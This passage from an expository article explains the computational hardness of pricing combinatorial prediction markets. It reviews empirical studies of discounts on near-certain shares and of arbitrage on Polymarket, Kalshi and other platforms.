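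If the market opens with no shares sold, the operator can lose at most *b* × ln *n*, where *n* is the number of outcomes, or $138.63 in the example. Hanson pointed out that a joint market on many yes-or-no events needs no larger subsidy than separate markets on each. Fifty such events have about 10¹⁵ joint outcomes, but with *b* at 100 the largest possible loss is $3,466, the same as for 50 separate markets.

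The main obstacle is computation, because the price formula adds up a term for every outcome, and a race with 20 horses has more than 10¹⁸ orders of finish. Chen and colleagues prove that calculating exact prices is #P-hard even if people can bet only that a certain horse will finish in a certain position. A fast way to calculate these prices would therefore also give a fast way to count the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check, and computer scientists consider it very unlikely that one exists.

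Their proof uses a counting problem known to be hard. A grid has a row for each of *n* horses and a column for each finishing position, and only some cells are allowed. The problem is to count the orders of finish that use only allowed cells.

1. Let *N* be one more than the number of all possible orders. Choose the number of shares that traders hold in each bet so that an allowed cell contributes a factor of *N* + 1 to the price formula and any other cell contributes a factor of *N*.
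2. The price of "horse 1 finishes first" then reveals the ratio between the formula's sum for a race without that horse and position and its sum for the whole race. Prices from smaller and smaller races give further ratios, and multiplying them together yields the sum for the whole race.
3. Divide that sum by *N*. Every order that uses a forbidden cell contributes a multiple of *N*, and every other order leaves a remainder of 1, so the total remainder is the number of allowed orders.

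The same is true of bets that one horse will beat another, and of some very restricted bets on combinations of yes-or-no events. Matching buyers and sellers can be much easier. An auctioneer who only matches orders can do so in polynomial time for bets on finishing positions.

*Efficiency of Constant Log Utility Market Makers* (2025) extends the hardness result beyond Hanson's formula to a class of market makers that set prices by keeping a utility function constant. But these results concern computing exact prices in the worst case, and some useful markets can be priced quickly. For a knockout tournament, Chen, Goel and Pennock found a fast method that stores the prices in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events depend directly on which. Pennock's *Price Updating in Combinatorial Prediction Markets with Bayesian Networks* (2012) describes which bets preserve the structure of such a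 network and discusses approximations for the others.

Hanson also suggested running several market makers on overlapping groups of events and letting traders bring their prices into line. This is closer to logical induction, which also leaves consistency to the traders. The operator of a joint market on sentences of arithmetic would face a further problem, because no program can always determine which combinations of truth values are possible.

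### Why a settled share can cost less than a dollar

In a logical inductor, a share counts as a full dollar in a trader's net worth as soon as the proposition is settled. In a real-money market, a buyer cannot spend that dollar until the platform pays it, so she has reasons to pay less than a dollar for the share even if she is sure of the outcome.

For months in 2025, traders on the platform Polymarket could buy a share that paid a dollar if Jesus Christ did not return that year for about 96 cents. Read as a probability, the price implies a 4% chance of the Second Coming. But Gebele and Matthes point out that a buyer would earn only about 4.2%, and would have to lock up her money for most of the year to do so. If she could earn as much elsewhere, 96 cents was a reasonable price for a certain dollar. They therefore model the price as

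price = probability × *D*(τ),

where *D*(τ) is the present value of a dollar that the platform will pay after a delay of τ. It covers the return that people could earn elsewhere, the inconvenience of not having the cash, and the risk that something goes wrong with the platform or its ruling.

Rulings take time and can go wrong. On Polymarket, anyone can propose an outcome, which becomes final after two hours if nobody disputes it. If someone does, holders of a digital token vote on the answer. Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, give the example of the 2024 World Blitz Championship in chess, where Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi were both declared winners. The market's rules allowed only one outcome to be true, so someone who knew the result might still not know which share would pay.

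Fees lower the price further. If a platform kept two cents of every winning dollar, nobody would pay more than 98 cents for a share, even a minute before the payment.

The effect of delay alone is hard to measure because a price of 96 cents may also reflect doubt about the outcome. Gebele and Matthes looked for markets where one side had cost at least 90 cents for seven days in a row and did not later reverse sharply. They used the highest prices at each length of time before settlement to estimate the annual return that traders required for locking up their money. The average was 3% to 7%, depending on how they drew the price curve. Any doubt still reflected in those prices would make the estimates too high.

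They then tested how much of the apparent mispricing this required return could explain. Among shares that cost at least 90 cents, each additional 100 days before settlement was associated with about 1.7 cents more underpricing. Correcting for the required return reduced this effect by 48% to 88%. The reduction was similar when they estimated the return from one set of events and applied it to others, so it was not just a result of estimating and testing on the same data.

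If near-certain shares trade below a dollar because traders' money is locked up until the payout, paying interest on that money should raise their prices. Kalshi pays such interest, and its near-certain shares stay closer to a dollar than comparable ones on Polymarket. This is only suggestive evidence, since the two platforms also differ in their users, fees and rules.

A small discount can remain even after the event is over. One Polymarket contract asked whether Russia would capture Kostyantynivka by 31 August 2025. Once the answer was clearly no, buyers offered 99.9 cents for the winning share, and holders who wanted cash at once could sell at that price. Gebele and Matthes found traders who specialise in buying such shares. The most profitable account in their data made nearly 35,000 of these trades, with a median profit of four cents and a median wait of about an hour, and earned $23,616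 in total.

### Profits from related contracts on Polymarket

The profit people make from mismatched prices is one measure of how well real traders enforce consistency. Saguillo and colleagues studied Polymarket contracts that ended between April 2024 and April 2025, covering 17,218 propositions on which traders could buy YES or NO shares. They looked for mismatched prices in records of completed trades, then searched each account's history for purchases or sales that together locked in a profit.

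| Where the mismatch was | What the prices should do | Estimated profit |
|---|---|---|
| Within one proposition | YES and NO add up to $1 | $10.6 million |
| Among the outcomes of one event | the YES shares add up to $1 | $29.0 million |
| Between separate markets | outcomes that must occur together cost the same | about $95,000 |

For the US elections of November 2024, the researchers had a language model examine 46,360 pairs of separate markets for logical relations. It labelled 1,576 pairs as dependent. An automatic check reduced these to 374, and a check by hand left 13. Most of the rejected pairs had a looser connection, such as one market on who would win a swing state and another on who would win the presidency. The profit between separate markets may therefore have been small partly because the search found few strict relations.

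The larger figures depend heavily on what counts as arbitrage. Saguillo and colleagues grouped trades that an account made within about an hour. If someone buys YES at 45 cents and, after the price has moved, buys NO at 40, she has locked in a profit of 15 cents. But YES and NO may never have cost a total of 85 cents at the same moment, and she took a risk between the two trades.

In *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026) used a stricter definition of profit. They counted a profit only if a trader either assembled a complete set of outcomes within ten minutes, or used Polymarket's conversion tool within about ten seconds of acquiring the necessary shares. For the same year, they found $291,424 in profits, about a hundredth of Saguillo and colleagues' figure for events with several outcomes.

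They also left out mismatches between YES and NO shares in a single proposition. Polymarket automatically shows an offer to buy YES at 40 cents as an offer to sell NO at 60 cents, so the two sets of offers should always mirror each other. In more than 308 million messages from one week in May 2026, Gebele and his co-authors found only 20 exceptions, which they attribute to data errors. Much of the $10.6 million therefore probably came from purchases at different moments. The two totals measure different things, but the smaller one is the better guide to how much risk-free profit was available.

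The conversion tool makes it possible to test whether delay keeps prices apart. Suppose exactly one of three candidates, A, B and C, will win. A NO share in A and a NO share in B together pay $2 if C wins and $1 otherwise. A dollar in cash and a YES share in C would be worth the same in either case. The tool lets traders exchange the two NO shares for the dollar and the YES share at any time. If the NO shares cost 70 and 60 cents and the YES share sells for 33 cents, a trader gains three cents immediately.

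The tool does not work in the other direction, so if the YES shares in all three candidates cost 97 cents together, a trader who buys them has to wait for the result to collect her dollar. Gebele and colleagues replayed the offers to buy and sell during sampled hours in April and May 2026. They found 2,098 episodes of mispricing in the direction the tool does not support and only 36 in the direction it does. They analyzed how long 624 of the episodes lasted, and 366 of those lasted at least 50 minutes.

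Actual profits show a similar pattern. Over a longer period that included events listed up to the end of 2025, traders earned about $1.09 million using the tool and $32,000 by holding complete sets until the result. The typical profit from one conversion fell from about a dollar in mid-2024 to about eight cents by early 2026, which suggests growing competition. This evidence fits the explanation that traders correct a mismatch faster when they can get their money back at once, though it doesn't prove that the tool caused the difference.

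The tool also reduces the discount on near-certain shares. Suppose an event has eight outcomes, seven of which almost certainly won't happen, and a near-certain share would otherwise cost 96 cents. A trader can exchange one NO share in each of the seven for $6 in cash and a YES share in the remaining outcome, worth 96 cents. The seven NO shares are therefore worth $6.96 together, or more than 99 cents each.

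### Implications during a basketball game

Bets on the margin of victory test a logical implication more cleanly. If a team wins by at least two points, it wins, so a share in "wins by at least two" should never cost more than a share in "wins". Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026), in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, recorded the best offers for 173 professional basketball games in February and March 2026, checking each market about every four to five seconds.

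When a share in "the favourite wins by at least two points" costs more than a share in "the favourite wins", a trader can buy "the favourite wins" and "the favourite does not win by at least two points" for less than a dollar together. At least one of these shares will pay a dollar, and both will if the favourite wins by exactly one point.

Cheng and colleagues found 290 such episodes, 279 of them during play and mostly near the end of a game, when a single basket can change the odds sharply. The median episode during play lasted 16 seconds, and prices violated the implication for only 0.18% of playing time. The median return was about 1%. In about three quarters of cases, the number of shares on offer limited the trade to an average of 15 shares, on which a 1% return is about 15 cents. No episode ended with both shares paying.

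Prices were least reliable after the final whistle, when anyone could look up the result. The median gap between the best offers to buy and to sell was about 4% before a game and about 10% during play. It reached 75% after the game because the traders who normally post offers had withdrawn and left old ones behind. The researchers excluded 233 apparent violations from this period, since nobody could have traded on them. A quoted price can therefore be far from the truth between the result and the payout because nobody is trading.

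### The same proposition on different platforms

When two platforms list the same proposition, a trader can buy YES on one and NO on the other and collect a dollar whatever happens. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price in Prediction Markets*, compared more than 100,000 events from ten platforms and found that about 6% had a counterpart on another platform with the same meaning or a strict logical relation to it. On the seven platforms with enough price data, even the most heavily traded matches typically had prices 2% to 4% away from being consistent with each other, after allowing for trading costs.

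Some pairs of equivalent contracts offered a sure profit for almost the whole time that both were open. Traders didn't take this profit because no platform accepts another's shares, so an arbitrageur needs money on both platforms and has to leave it there until the event is over. If the pair costs 97 cents and pays a dollar after a year, she earns about 3%, which may be less than she could earn elsewhere. High fees can also exceed the difference in price and leave no profit.

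Two contracts with nearly the same wording may also pay out differently. Kalshi and Polymarket both had markets on the highest temperature in New York, but Kalshi used the weather station in Central Park and Polymarket used the one at LaGuardia Airport. The stations often record different temperatures, so a trader who bought YES on one platform and NO on the other could lose both bets.
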